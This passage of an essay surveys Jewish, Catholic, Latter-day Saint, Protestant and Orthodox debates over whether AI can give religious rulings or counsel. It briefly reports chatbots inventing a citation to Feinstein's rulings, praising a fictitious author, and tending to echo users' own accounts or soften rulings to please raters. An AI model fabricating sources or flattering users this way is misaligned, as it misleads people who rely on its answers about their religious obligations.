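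Wiederblank also argues that psak is not like mathematics. Moshe Feinstein in New York and Shlomo Zalman Auerbach in Jerusalem, two of the leading authorities of the twentieth century, sometimes studied the same sources and ruled differently. Wiederblank considers both of them right, although a student of Feinstein must follow Feinstein. If so, "more likely to be right" is a poor reason to prefer a machine. But this view is also hard to reconcile with his imagined exam, because the examiners would need some way to tell a good answer from a bad one. They could presumably still grade answers for competence, but then a machine could also do well.

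Another reason given against machine rulings is that rabbis receive help from heaven. Wiederblank quotes Nahmanides, a thirteenth-century Catalan rabbi, who wrote that God guards his devoted servants from error, and asks who can say that a machine would receive the same help. Chaim Hillel Raskin, a rabbi in the Israeli city of Petah Tikva, supports the idea with a story in *AI Paskening Halacha*. When Ezekiel Landau, later the chief rabbi of Prague, was young, people challenged him with questions. He answered all of them correctly except one they had made up, because heaven did not help him with a question that had no real case behind it.

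Not all Orthodox rabbis accept this argument. Gil Student, in Jewish Vues' *Is an AI Posek Kosher?*, asks whom the help is for. If God helps for the rabbi's sake, a machine has done nothing to deserve it, but if he helps for the asker's sake, he could do so through a machine. Raskin's story also implies that correct answers to real questions are a sign of God's help, so a machine that kept giving them would appear to have it.

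Wiederblank also appeals to the chain of teachers who handed down Jewish law. Maimonides, the twelfth-century codifier, listed forty generations from Moses to Rav Ashi, an editor of the Talmud. A student learns from a teacher how much weight to give hardship or established custom, which books often leave out, and then adds something of his own. Wiederblank fears that a machine ruling entirely from the writings of earlier masters would end this development.

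### What a rabbi notices about a case

Wiederblank's other four reasons concern skills. He concedes that developers could in theory train a machine to consider personal circumstances, although he found this inconceivable in 2024.

One skill is weighing the values behind the law. The Talmud teaches that the whole Torah exists to promote peace, so a posek considers whether a ruling will do so, often without mentioning it in the written opinion. Wiederblank cites the Orthodox scholar Aharon Lichtenstein, who distinguished choosing among legal opinions in the study hall from applying the chosen law to a particular person. The written opinions a model learns from contain much more of the first than of the second.

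A posek must also foresee what people will do with the answer. Feinstein considered workers who had to say their morning prayers before daylight. Strictly speaking, it was too early to say the blessing over tefillin, the small leather boxes of scripture that men wear for weekday prayers. He told ordinary people to say it anyway, because he feared that skipping it would lead them to take the commandment lightly.

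Wiederblank also cites two rulings from the summer of 1969, when Feinstein forbade microphones on the Sabbath and, eight days later, permitted hearing aids. Wiederblank thinks part of the difference comes from a great scholar's sense of how each decision would affect the Sabbath. But Feinstein's opinions, which Wiederblank reprints, contain a good deal of reasoning that a model could learn: the public hears a microphone but not a hearing aid, few people need hearing aids, and a deaf person who cannot hear cars may be in danger.

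A harder claim to rebut is that rabbis sometimes know the answer first and look for the reasons later. Joseph B. Soloveitchik, a great-grandson of the rabbi in the story about the Passover milk, admitted this when he ruled on drafting rabbis as military chaplains. "From the very outset I was prejudiced in favor of the project," he wrote. Wiederblank regards such intuition as a virtue in someone steeped in the Torah. Critics of a machine might call the same thing bias, and neither side has a neutral way to decide which intuitions are good.

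The posek must also know the person asking. Wiederblank says he answers someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder very differently from others. Rabbis who examined doubtful chickens used to tell the owner, "give the meat to a pauper", because the law allowed it only in hardship. A poor family could eat the chicken, but a family who could buy another could not.

Raskin adds that a rabbi considers how observant the asker is, and that this is why rabbis often give conflicting rulings on the same question. He also thinks rabbis should not forbid something just because it is doubtful, since an unnecessary prohibition can lead to a violation elsewhere. He admits that rabbis have also been reluctant to answer some questions by phone or text, so this part of his case applies to any adviser who cannot see the asker.

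The last skill Wiederblank requires of a posek is originality. When a critic objected that Feinstein had contradicted great earlier authorities, Feinstein replied that the Torah is not dead and that a qualified posek must rule as he understands it. Wiederblank argues that AI can store and extrapolate but cannot truly create. He concedes that most rulings are not creative, but says a posek must still be capable of creativity. His claim that AI cannot truly create was open to dispute in 2024, and progress in AI has since weakened it.

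His colleague Joshua Waxman, a computer scientist, wrote the companion essay about the errors of the chatbots he tested. He altered an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon treating his son turns out to be the boy's mother. In Waxman's version the mother dies, but ChatGPT still answered that the surgeon was the mother. It also praised the articles of Jacob Grunstein, a contributor Waxman had invented. Rabbis have run into such errors at work. Yitzi Genack, a rabbi in Pittsburgh, told Jewish Action, the Orthodox Union's magazine, that AI gave him a paragraph supposedly from Feinstein's collected rulings, with an exact citation. When he checked the book, the passage wasn't there.

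OpenAI has replaced the models Waxman tested, but one of his worries does not depend on their mistakes. Companies train chatbots to give answers that their raters find decent, and halakha often offends modern opinion. A priest with certain physical blemishes may not serve in the Temple, for example, and halakha forbids a Jew to marry a non-Jew. Waxman fears that a model would soften such rulings. He considers training one on rabbinic texts alone but thinks there are too few. Broyde puts the largest rabbinic database at under ten billion words, far fewer than developers use to train a general-purpose model.

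### The case that nothing in principle bars a machine

Michael Avraham, an Israeli rabbi who trained as a physicist, argues in *On Technological Phobias and AI Rulings* that most objections to AI rulings are fears presented as arguments. He wrote the column within months of ChatGPT's release, and his website now offers a chatbot based on his writings.

Avraham's argument depends on a distinction between formal authority and the authority of an expert. Jews had to obey the Sanhedrin, the ancient high court, because of what it was. A modern posek has only the authority of an expert. Nobody has to obey him, but people reasonably assume his rulings are likely to be correct. If a machine shows the same expertise, people have the same reason to rely on it. Avraham suggests testing this by having poskim assess the machine's rulings, perhaps starting with the ordination exams. He concedes that a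 community may give its local rabbi formal authority, but says it could give the same authority to anyone.

Avraham then answers Yaakov Ariel, an Israeli rabbi who holds that only human reason can decide Jewish law. Ariel cites Menashe Klein, an earlier authority, who preferred a Torah scroll that a person had checked incorrectly to one that a computer had checked correctly. Avraham calls this absurd, since a scribe's error is on the parchment whether or not anyone notices it, and he sees no reason to prefer the checker who missed it.

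One of Avraham's readers defends Ariel by arguing that Jews breathe air full of bacteria, although a strict deduction might forbid it, because the Torah was not given to angels and human judgement decides what counts as a reasonable reading. Avraham replies that software can reason inexactly too, and that he judges arguments, not the people who make them. Judging arguments works for a scholar like Avraham, but for someone who cannot do so, he says, a rabbi is in effect a body of knowledge that reasons in ways the asker finds sensible, and AI could be the same.

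Avraham also disagrees with Yuval Cherlow, an Israeli rabbi who argued at a conference that a posek must rule differently for different people and that many people ask a halakhic question because they want a relationship with the rabbi. Avraham replies that people who want a rabbi's attention should go to a rabbi. He thinks that AI may learn to tailor rulings, but he does not want the posek to tailor them at all. He wants the posek to describe the options and their "prices" and let the asker choose. A family with a chicken that may not be kosher would hear that most authorities forbid it, that some permit it in hardship, and what the consequences of each choice would be. The family would then decide whether they were poor enough.

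This makes Avraham's case stronger but narrower. A machine could certainly do the work he describes, but Bleich's definition of psak requires choosing between conflicting opinions, and Avraham leaves that choice to the asker. Broyde objects to letting people decide whether their own need is great enough to justify a lenient view, citing the Latin maxim that nobody should be a judge in their own case.

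Avraham and Wiederblank disagree most deeply about Deuteronomy 17. Avraham accepts that a Sanhedrin of machines would raise a real question about authority, but he denies that today's rabbis inherited the Sanhedrin's powers. Wiederblank follows *Sefer ha-Chinuch* in thinking that, to a large degree, they did. Jewish practice gives each of them some support. Jews choose their own rabbi, as they would any expert, which fits Avraham's view. But once a rabbi has ruled on a particular piece of meat, they may not seek a second ruling on it, which fits Wiederblank's.

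Hershel Schachter, a leading authority at Wiederblank's own seminary, partly agrees with Avraham. He said in a 2023 podcast that a psak need not come from a human mind, and that a program would give a valid one if it calculated a conclusion from a database of halakhic facts. Waxman suspects Schachter was picturing a program that follows rules people have written, not a language model. Students later showed Schachter that ChatGPT had misreported his view on the blue dye for ritual fringes. According to Waxman, Schachter still thought a perfect program might give a valid psak, but added that it would have to recognise hardship and similar circumstances as well as people do. Nobody has built such a program, but Schachter's condition concerns what a machine can do, unlike Wiederblank's strongest reasons.

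### A learned machine outside the covenant

Student considers whether an AI could rule on Jewish law if it had mastered all of rabbinic literature and reasoned like a rabbi with perfect recall. He compares such an AI to a learned gentile, and admits he knows of no text that bars a gentile from serving as a posek.

He therefore looks for a reason in the Shulchan Arukh's distinction between repeating a decision from a book and making a new one. A new ruling decides what the law is in a particular case, and Isaac of Corbeil, a thirteenth-century French rabbi, counted issuing one as a commandment in its own right. Student concludes that only someone bound by the commandments can issue a new ruling, so a qualified Jewish man, woman or even child could be a posek, but a gentile or an AI could not.

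Student thinks the AI could still tell the public how existing authorities have ruled, perhaps better than any person, and gather sources for a rabbi. He presents his theory as a suggestion, and its weak point is the inference that because ruling is a commandment, only a person bound by that commandment can produce a valid ruling. When a reader asked Avraham whether his argument would let a gentile rule, he said yes, if the gentile could be trusted to tell the truth.

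Broyde also thinks that rabbis could get around Student's objection if AI proves accurate. On Passover, Jews eat matzah that someone has made with the commandment in mind. A machine has no intentions, so rabbis who permit machine-made matzah count the intention of the person running it. An AI's ruling could similarly belong to its operator. But the person who runs a matzah machine knows it will produce matzah, whereas the person who sets up a chatbot does not know what it will tell a stranger next year. The comparison would be closer if a rabbi read and adopted each answer, but then the rabbi would be the posek.

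### Broyde's test of ChatGPT

In many synagogues, men descended from the ancient priests bless the congregation. In 2023 Broyde tried an experiment on whether such a man may do so if he is married to another man, a question that almost nobody had written about. His own answer, in a separate article, was that halakha permits it, although a community could forbid it as an exceptional measure.

He uploaded the Hebrew texts his article used, piece by piece, and had ChatGPT 4.0 translate them. None of the texts mentioned same-sex marriage. He then asked it for about 500 words on whether, given these texts, halakha allowed the man to give the blessing.

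ChatGPT replied that sins do not generally disqualify a priest, because the blessing comes from God and nobody should tell a sinner to neglect a commandment as well. It listed two exceptions, a priest who publicly breaks the Sabbath and one who marries a woman forbidden to priests. Same-sex relations fell under neither, so it concluded that the man "may technically still be allowed" to give the blessing. Broyde had it try again and thought the second answer was better because it identified the disqualifying offences as mainly those that apply only to priests.

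He next asked for a 2,500-word essay, and this time ChatGPT wrote that many authorities would probably consider the man ineligible. Finally he asked for the strongest case against the man. ChatGPT argued that letting him bless the congregation would suggest that his marriage was acceptable under halakha, and called this *marit ayin*, a rabbinic term for how an act looks to others. Broyde observed that ChatGPT used the term loosely, as ordinary Jews do. In the Talmud it applies when a permitted act looks like a forbidden one.

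Broyde compared judging the answers to grading law exams. He was surprised by how good they were, though he ranked the long essay below the short answers and noted that ChatGPT had not fully connected its sources. A colleague, Paul Wolpe, then asked ChatGPT the same question from his own account without the texts, and Broyde called that answer "almost worthless" as Jewish law. Broyde also tried RavGPT, a chatbot that specialised in halakha. It said that the man could not give the blessing, a reply Broyde judged well written but plainly wrong.

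The comparison with Wolpe's answer shows how much the sources helped. Steven Weiner, a friend of Broyde's, pointed out that choosing them had been much of the work. ChatGPT was given a few relevant texts, so its task was something like a reading comprehension test, whereas a posek has to find those texts among thousands.

The experiment has other limits. Broyde tested one question and graded the answers himself, after reaching a conclusion that ChatGPT's first answers shared. Other Orthodox rabbis might well have graded them lower. The model also moved from "may be allowed" to "probably ineligible" when Broyde asked for a longer answer, and a posek who did that would lose his congregation's trust. ChatGPT never issued a ruling either. Its answers ended by reporting disagreement or referring him to a rabbi, and one included the words "not a halachic ruling". The experiment shows what a 2023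 model could do with good sources, and Broyde would welcome a newer test.

He bases his own conclusion on a comparison with American judges. He thinks AI could take over the work of federal appeals judges, who follow precedent and decide from a written record, but is less suited to replace trial judges, who watch witnesses, or Supreme Court justices, who may change the rules. Many rabbis resemble trial judges or Supreme Court justices, and Jewish law has nothing like an appeals court.

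Broyde therefore sides with David Cohen, a rabbi who said in the same podcast as Schachter that a posek must take religious responsibility for the ruling and give the answer that is right for that asker. In Jewish law, a posek may revive a minority opinion for someone in great need. To do the same, an AI would have to recognise the need as well as know the opinion. Broyde says AI has much further to go before it can do this, but he does not rule it out. If fixed rules settle every dispute, as a stricter theory holds, he expects that AI will eventually be able to give a psak.

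### Bans and denominational rulings

In June 2023, 25 Haredi (strictly Orthodox) rabbis signed a public ban on AI chatbots, for reasons that had little to do with psak. According to Jacob Schacter's *Jewish Technophobia* (Sapir, 2023), they considered the chatbots' output full of heresy and warned that users would fall into "a minefield of danger". Twenty-nine Haredi rabbis had condemned the internet in similar terms in 2000. A perfectly accurate halakhic chatbot would satisfy Schachter's condition, but the signatories' objection would still apply if it could also discuss heresy.

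The bans have not ended discussion within these communities. NEWSru, a Russian-language Israeli news site, reported in August 2026 that the Skver Hasidim had banned AI as a "window to heresy" after ChatGPT appeared, and that Hasidic communities in the United States were debating whether to allow it. In October, *The Jewish Case Against AI* (Byron, 2026), an article in The Nation, described Haredi rabbis' continuing opposition to AI, which they see as a threat to the whole social fabric.

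The Conservative movement, which regards halakha as binding but open to change, addressed AI before ChatGPT existed. On 19 June 2019, its law committee approved a responsum, a written legal opinion, by Daniel Nevins. Nevins concluded that machines may help people with momentous decisions but that a human must remain responsible, especially in matters of life and death.

An extract in Scribe Quarterly (2025), a Jewish magazine, shows how Nevins reasoned from a Talmudic discussion of theft. In Jewish law a courtyard can acquire things on its owner's behalf, so the Talmud considers a theft in which the "agent" is a courtyard that a goat has wandered into. Ravina says that an agent is guilty only if bound by the commandments, and Rav Sama says that the agent must be free to refuse. A courtyard meets neither condition, and Nevins finds that a self-driving car does not either, so the person who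 uses it is liable. By the same reasoning, a Jew who acts on a chatbot's answer would remain responsible for the decision.

The Reform movement, which treats halakha more as guidance than as binding law, has ruled on a different question, AI authorship. Feivel Strauss, a rabbi in Palm Beach, used AI to write poems for services and asked whether he could take credit for them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Authorship* (responsum 5784.2), a committee of the Central Conference of American Rabbis compared him to someone who hires a builder and then says "I built this house". The committee said that hiding the AI's part would be deception, but that he could write "I created this poem using AI". It also quoted an AI developer's view that a program cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility. The same objection would apply to a program acting as a posek, but the committee did not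 discuss rulings.

Neither movement appears to have issued a newer ruling on whether AI can give a psak. Nevins's list of approved responsa runs to May 2026 and includes no newer one on AI, and the CCAR reprinted the authorship responsum in its quarterly in autumn 2025. Orthodox Jews have no central body to settle the matter, so individual rabbis continue to give their views.

Aharon Harel, the head of an Israeli yeshiva, uses AI almost daily but warns against treating it as a halakhic authority, according to *ChatGPT and the Shulchan Aruch* (Amar, 2026), published on 3 December. Harel's reason, as NEWSru reported three days later, is that a ruling depends on the personal and spiritual qualities of the person who gives it as well as on texts and logic.

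A friend of Wiederblank's, writing in Israel National News, calls the arguments in the "Ten Reasons" entirely correct but still wants rabbis to help developers make chatbots better at halakha. He recalls that scholars once hesitated to put legal works online because readers might misapply them, but changed their minds when they saw how many people who would never have called a rabbi were asking Google. He expects the same people to ask a chatbot, whether or not its answer counts as a psak.

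## Churches: spiritual counsel needs a person with faith and a conscience

Muftis and rabbis give rulings, so Muslims and Jews have argued mostly about whether an AI's answer could count as one. In most churches, nobody rules on private moral questions in that way. A Catholic woman deciding about her dying father's ventilator may ask a priest, but she must make the judgement of conscience herself. Church leaders therefore object instead that AI has no conscience and no relationship with God, and that people who confide in it may turn away from God and one another.

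### The Vatican on intelligence and responsibility

*Antiqua et Nova* is the fullest Catholic statement of this view. The Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture and education published it on 28 January 2025 with the approval of Pope Francis. They wrote it chiefly for people who hand on the faith, such as parents, teachers, pastors and bishops.

The Vatican distinguishes two meanings of "intelligence". Computer scientists usually call a machine intelligent if it produces the results an intelligent person would, however it gets them. In Catholic thought, intelligence belongs to the whole person, including the body, the feelings and the desire for truth. People can learn from an illness, from making peace with someone or from a sunset, whereas AI has only data about such things. The Vatican concludes that AI is a product of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it.

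The Vatican concludes from this account of intelligence that only a human being, not a machine, is a moral agent, someone who decides freely, listens to conscience and accepts the consequences. It says responsibility must therefore stay with the people who design, run and use AI. If the woman follows a chatbot's advice to withdraw the ventilator, she has made the decision. Daniel Nevins reached a similar conclusion for Jews from the Talmud's discussion of theft.

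The Vatican applies the same reasoning to comfort. It says empathy means recognising another person as unique and grasping the meaning even of their silences, which a program that writes sympathetic phrases does not do. It adds that AI may help people form real connections with each other, but that those who put it in the place of God and other people risk exchanging real relationships for "a lifeless image".

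The harshest passage concerns people who look to AI for meaning. The Vatican thinks AI may be more seductive than the idols mocked in Psalm 115, which have mouths but do not speak, because AI at least seems to speak. It warns that anyone who treats AI as a greater "Other" with whom to share life's responsibilities risks making a substitute for God, and is really worshipping humanity's own work. This hardly applies to a parishioner who asks a chatbot what the Church teaches about ventilators, though it comes closer to someone who asks whether God has forgiven her and feels relief at the reply.

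The Vatican writes that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment", and "currently" leaves room for progress, as "until now" did in Ayyad's fatwa. The central claim, about moral agency, has no such qualification, and a footnote adds that even a future machine that appeared truly intelligent would remain "functional in nature". Better chatbots therefore cannot refute that claim, because it depends on a Christian account of human beings as unions of body and soul made in God's image. It will persuade few people who reject that account.

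### Leo XIV on the chatbot as oracle and friend

Leo XIV, who became pope after Francis died in April 2025, has written more directly than Francis did about chatbots as advisers. In *Preserving Human Voices and Faces*, his message of 24 January 2026 for the Church's World Day of Social Communications, he warns against "naive and unquestioning reliance" on AI as an all-knowing friend and an "oracle" of all advice.

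He argues that people who let a program think for them will become worse at thinking, and he compares this to the servant burying his talents in Jesus's parable. He also worries about relationships. Chatbots are always available and excessively "affectionate", and they adapt to each user. Someone who confides in them instead of in people ends up in "a world of mirrors" and misses the chance to deal with others who are different.

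If a man describes a quarrel with his brother to a chatbot, it may repeat his own version in kinder words. Training on human ratings can make models more likely to do this. A cousin who knows both brothers might tell him that he started it. A developer can also train a chatbot to challenge its users, and it could ask the man how his brother would tell the story, but it still would not know the brothers as the cousin does.

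Leo accepts some uses of AI. He wants schools to teach people to treat it as a tool, and he tells users to check its sources elsewhere. Dar al-Ifta set a similar limit when it forbade relying on AI "independently or entirely" to interpret the Quran.

He returned to the subject in *Magnifica humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal teaching letter) of May 2026. Paragraphs 99 and 100 summarize the Catholic case against AI as a moral adviser. Leo writes that AI has no moral conscience and does not bear the consequences of what it recommends, and that a person who relies on it can lose the wish for human bonds. Yet he grants that simulated advice can be "at times genuinely helpful".

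An encyclical carries more authority than a note from Vatican departments, so this concession makes it hard for Catholics to argue that all advice from a machine is unsound. Leo's objections concern the adviser and the effect on the user. Philosophy and theology can address whether AI has a conscience, but whether talking to it weakens the wish for company is a question about behaviour. The answer to that second question may differ between a widower who talks to a chatbot every night and a woman who asks it one question before she rings her sister.

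### Why software cannot absolve

Catholics confess serious sins to a priest, who may advise them, gives them a penance and absolves them. Canon 965 of the Church's Code of Canon Law allows only a priest to absolve. He also needs a faculty, an authorisation that usually comes from his bishop, although any priest may absolve a person in danger of death. Under the same code, only a baptised man can become a priest and only a human being can be baptised, so an AI program cannot give absolution, however wise its advice.

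The rule that only a priest can absolve sins has little to do with the priest's own conscience. In 1551 the Council of Trent condemned the opinion that priests in mortal sin lose the power to absolve. A priest who feels no remorse for his own grave sins can therefore absolve a penitent, as long as he intends to do what the Church does, while even a saintly nun cannot. So the Church's firmest rule on this subject does not show that someone must be good to give good advice.

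Personal judgement matters more in the rest of the priest's work. Canon 978 describes him as both judge and physician, and Canon 979 requires him to question penitents prudently, considering their age and condition. If someone confesses to stealing from an employer, the priest may have to decide whether the thief means to repay the money, because he should not absolve someone who has no intention of changing. A chatbot could help the thief prepare by explaining what restitution involves. Even the Catholic chapel in Lucerne that put an AI Jesus in a confessional in 2024 did not offer absolution.

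Confession also has a secrecy that chatbots lack. A priest who directly reveals what a penitent has told him incurs automatic excommunication, and since 1988 Church law has also punished anyone who records a confession with a technical device. A company may store a user's chatbot conversation, and a court may order the company to hand it over.

Orthodox Christians also confess in the presence of a priest. www1.ru's *Neural networks will not replace a priest* (2026) reported in May that Vladimir Legoyda, who heads the Moscow Patriarchate's department for relations with society and the media, had ruled out AI in sacraments and confession. In the full interview, translated in OrthoChristian's *There Are Areas Where Artificial Intelligence Should Not Be Allowed*, he calls talk of confessing to an electronic assistant "completely unacceptable", though he would let a priest use AI to find material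 for a sermon. He does not explain why, but the Russian rite suggests a reason. The priest tells the penitent that Christ is standing there unseen to receive the confession and that he himself is only a witness, and a chatbot cannot bear witness before God.

### Latter-day Saints: inspiration takes work

On 16 December 2025, The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints published a new section on the appropriate use of AI (38.8.47) in the General Handbook it uses to govern all its congregations. According to the church's *Church Handbook Offers Enduring Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, the main points are that AI "cannot replace the gift of divine inspiration" or the work a person must do to receive it, and that conversations with AI cannot substitute for relationships with God and other people.

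Latter-day Saints believe that God answers members' own questions through the Holy Ghost. In the Doctrine and Covenants, a book of revelations that they treat as scripture, God rebukes Oliver Cowdery, an early member, for expecting an answer just by asking. God tells him to study the question out in his mind first and then ask whether his conclusion is right. A member choosing between two jobs should therefore weigh them, decide, and pray for confirmation. A chatbot could help her compare salaries and commutes, but if she let it decide for her, she would skip the work that God requires, even if it picked the better job.

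The handbook adds four principles for members' church duties:

- Any use of AI should be positive and uphold the church's standards and teachings.
- AI cannot replace the work and spiritual guidance that go into talks, lessons, prayers or blessings, though it can help with research, editing and translation.
- Leaders should not rely on AI to advise members on medical, financial, legal or other sensitive matters.
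- Members should not enter sensitive information into AI tools that the church does not provide or manage.

The rule on advice applies to leaders. A bishop, the lay leader of a congregation, should not ask a chatbot whether a couple ought to declare bankruptcy and then pass on its answer. The handbook suggests that competent professionals may help members who need more than spiritual guidance. Most bishops are volunteers without legal or medical training, so the rule also protects members from amateur advice that sounds polished. The section does not forbid the couple to ask the chatbot themselves. According to the full text on LDS365, an unofficial site, members should check AI output for accuracy.

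The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints also offers its own AI tools. The church-owned Deseret News (2025) reported in March that an AI assistant could search the handbook and summarise what it found, and that the church told users to verify the answers through the links. The church's *Principles for Church Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes AI as a tool that can help people reach "divinely appointed sources" but does not replace them. An assistant that finds the right page of the handbook fits that description, but one that told a member what God wanted her to do would not.

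Few other churches could issue such rules. At a May 2026 summit in Athens, evangelical and Jewish leaders told Gerrit Gong, the apostle who has spoken most about AI, that their communities had no similar central authority (Deseret News, 2026).

### Protestant and Orthodox statements

The Southern Baptist Convention is the largest Protestant denomination in the United States. Its churches govern themselves and are not bound by its resolutions, but its leaders have addressed AI repeatedly. Its Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission published a statement of principles on AI in 2019, and the convention adopted a resolution on AI in 2023.

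In April 2026, pastors, professors and officials from each of the Southern Baptist Convention's national bodies met near Nashville to write guidance for ministers. The *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026), which the convention's publishing house, Lifeway Christian Resources, released in June, says that AI should "never replace counseling, personal discipleship, and mentoring". It calls AI systems impersonal, however well they imitate human connection, and adds that they are not "moral subjects" and cannot experience God's saving message. The last point concerns faith more than conscience, because a Baptist mentor talks about salvation as someone who needed it too.

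The Southern Baptist Convention itself adopted a related resolution in Orlando that June. *On the Nature and Importance of the Physically Gathered Church* (2026) states that digital tools "cannot replace the personal ministry of pastors and members". It does not name AI, but it cites Matthew 18, in which Jesus explains how to confront a fellow believer who has sinned, first in private, then with one or two others and finally before the church. A chatbot can describe that procedure but cannot take part in it, because it is not a church member with a duty to confront others.

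The Church of England's General Synod approved a motion touching on AI in February 2024, but it was about the dignity of work (Church of England, 2024). Sarah Mullally, the Archbishop of Canterbury, addressed counsel more directly in a House of Lords speech on 5 June 2026. She said that people are turning to chatbots for "comfort or wisdom" when they are lonely, grieving or anxious (Archbishop of Canterbury, 2026). A former nurse, she does not think a machine should ever replace the person who sits at a patient's bedside to deliver very bad news.

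She also says that generative AI "cannot tell right from wrong, fact from fiction", and cites a study in which chatbots invented information between 3% and 27% of the time. Those figures match tests of models from 2023, so they are a poor guide to current ones. Her objection about right and wrong is stronger if she means that chatbots don't care whether people do wrong, because a current chatbot will say that forging a contract is wrong and explain why.

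The Russian Orthodox Church has no single document or council decision on AI, according to OrthoChristian's *Orthodox Attitude Toward AI*, but Patriarch Kirill discussed AI advisers with its Supreme Church Council in June 2025. The Greek Orthodoxia News Agency reported that he acknowledged people consult AI as they would a personal psychologist, and that talking to a machine can be faster and sometimes richer in meaning than talking to a person. But he feared that people who stopped communicating with each other would lose the ability to love and forgive. He said they would then be unable to tell good from evil, which would signal the age of the Antichrist. His final predictions are speculative, but he shares the concern about human bonds in Leo's encyclical.

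Patriarch Daniel of Bulgaria put more weight on the believer's own effort. He said in September 2025 that AI must not create the illusion that it can replace prayer and ascetic struggle, according to UOJ's *Patriarch of Bulgaria*. A Latter-day Saint could say much the same about inspiration.

### When every believer may interpret scripture

Catholics can object that a chatbot has no share in the magisterium, but this means little to a Baptist, who does not accept the magisterium's authority. She delegates so little authority to others that a chatbot has little to take over. Acts praises the Jews of Berea for checking Paul's preaching against the scriptures every day. If even an apostle's preaching could be checked, a Baptist can treat a chatbot's answer much as she treats her pastor's, as a suggestion to test against the Bible.

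A divorced Baptist who asks a chatbot whether she may remarry has to notice when its answer is an interpretation. Some Christians read Matthew 19 as allowing remarriage after a spouse's adultery, and 1 Corinthians 7 as allowing it after an unbelieving spouse leaves. Others think that neither passage permits it while the first spouse is alive. If the chatbot presents the permissive reading as simply what the Bible says, she may look up the verses and think they confirm it. A pastor is no more neutral than a chatbot, but she knows which church he belongs to. Christian Today's *Concerns raised over theological bias in AI Bible chatbots* describes research in which AI answers tended to favour evangelical interpretations, while users often assumed that the answers were neutral.

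In the same article, the biblical theologian Zoltán Schwáb warns that easy answers may undermine the formative struggle of interpreting scripture. Hayim ben Bezalel made a similar complaint about printed codes in the sixteenth century. Schwáb's warning is especially relevant to Protestants, because their churches ask every believer to read scripture for themselves.

Protestant teaching also weakens the argument from ordination. Martin Luther wrote in 1519 that where there is no priest, any Christian can absolve another, even a woman or a child, because forgiveness depends on Christ's promise and not on the speaker's office. He had one Christian speaking to another in mind, although his reasoning might seem to make the promise just as good on a screen as on a printed page. The Southern Baptist statement also relies on the person instead of the office. It calls making disciples "a uniquely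 human practice" and says that only the Holy Spirit can bring about spiritual growth. A critic could reply that a Spirit who works through printed Bibles could also work through chatbots. The statement partly agrees, since it accepts that God uses technology, including AI, to carry the gospel and objects only to treating AI as a minister.

### Does a good adviser need a conscience?

AI advice could still be good even if AI has no conscience. Christian tradition contains evidence that sound teaching can come from an unsuitable teacher. In Matthew 23, Jesus tells the crowd to do what the scribes and Pharisees teach but not to copy what they do. Teresa of Ávila, the sixteenth-century Spanish nun and writer on prayer, complains in her autobiography that half-educated confessors, who presumably had consciences, did her great harm by telling her that grave sins were minor ones. She recommends learned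 advisers, even those who do not practise the kind of prayer they are advising on.

Catholic teaching even gives a reason to prefer the more accurate adviser. According to the Catechism, people who act on a mistaken conscience are not to blame if they could not have known better, but they are if they took little trouble to find out what was right. If a chatbot explained the Church's teaching on ventilators more reliably than the overworked priest in the woman's parish, taking trouble might include asking the chatbot. A Muslim who asks a machine loses the protection of a qualified mufti's answer, while the Catholic woman has less to lose because she must judge for herself no matter who advises her.

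An adviser's conscience can still be a reason to trust her when nobody can check the advice. People can test a chatbot on questions with known answers, such as which treatments the Church lets families refuse, but they cannot easily test it on whether a daughter should take in the elderly father who used to beat her. On such questions, they often judge the adviser by her life, and they have reason to listen to a woman who has lived through something similar. Legoyda says in his interview that the wider the gap between what people teach and how they live, the less likely they are to reach anyone. A chatbot has no life to compare with its teaching. The woman's experience is a good reason to value her advice but not a conclusive one, since what was right for her may be wrong for the daughter.

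The churches' best reply is that people need more from counsel than sound advice. Suppose a chatbot correctly sets out the Church's teaching for the woman with the dying father, asks what he wanted and helps her see that she has been confusing his exhaustion with her own. A friend from the parish would have explained the teaching less clearly, but would have come to the hospital, prayed with her and still been there a year later if she began to doubt her decision. Christians believe that people grow by loving God and their neighbours, so for them this company is part of the purpose of counsel, and better answers from a chatbot would not supply it. Leo can therefore keep his position while admitting that simulated advice sometimes helps.

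This reply gives the woman a reason to want the friend but not to refuse the chatbot, since she could have both. It also depends on a trustworthy person being available. Many priests serve several parishes and have little time for each family. Some Catholics were abused by the clergy who were supposed to guide them, and have reason to doubt that a human adviser is safer. A church that tells them to confide in a person also has to provide someone they can trust.

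If Leo is right that chatbots can make people stop wanting human bonds, the woman might never call her friend, and the reply would become a reason to avoid chatbots. Much would depend on how the chatbot behaved. *Antiqua et Nova* approves of AI that helps people form genuine connections, and a chatbot could do that by answering the woman's question and then asking who could sit with her tonight.

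## Rules for clergy and chaplains who use AI in their work

A believer who asks a priest a question may still get a chatbot's answer if the priest consulted one. Al-Sharif's guidelines for muftis and the Latter-day Saint handbook limit how far an adviser may rely on AI. The pope, some Catholic dioceses and an American association of chaplains have now addressed the same problem.

### The pope's request about homilies

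On 19 February 2026, after a public speech to the priests of Rome, Pope Leo XIV answered four of their questions off camera. According to the English text in *Meeting with the Clergy of the Diocese of Rome* (2026), he asked them to "resist the temptation to prepare homilies with artificial intelligence". A homily is the sermon at Mass. *Pope tells priests to use their brains, not AI, to write homilies* (Mancini, 2026) reports that a priest who was there recalled Leo saying he sees and hears of this happening.

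Leo's first reason was that the mind needs exercise, just as muscles die if people do not use them. His more important reason was that giving a homily means sharing one's faith, and AI "will never be able to share the faith". Parishioners, he said, want to see that their own priest has known and loved Christ.

Paul Scherz, a theologian at Notre Dame, had similarly argued to the American bishops the previous November that writing a homily shapes the pastor as he engages with scripture, according to Catholic News Agency's *U.S. bishops receive briefing on artificial intelligence* (2025).

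Both arguments also count against borrowing a homily from a book, which priests have done for centuries. Augustine, whose religious order Leo belongs to, allowed it in *On Christian Teaching*, where he wrote that a preacher who speaks well but cannot compose may memorise a better writer's sermon. But a believer wrote that sermon, so the congregation still hears somebody's faith. A priest could reply that he too believes every line of an AI draft that he keeps. Even then, he has not spent time thinking about what Sunday's reading means for particular parishioners, such as a family whose child he buried that week.

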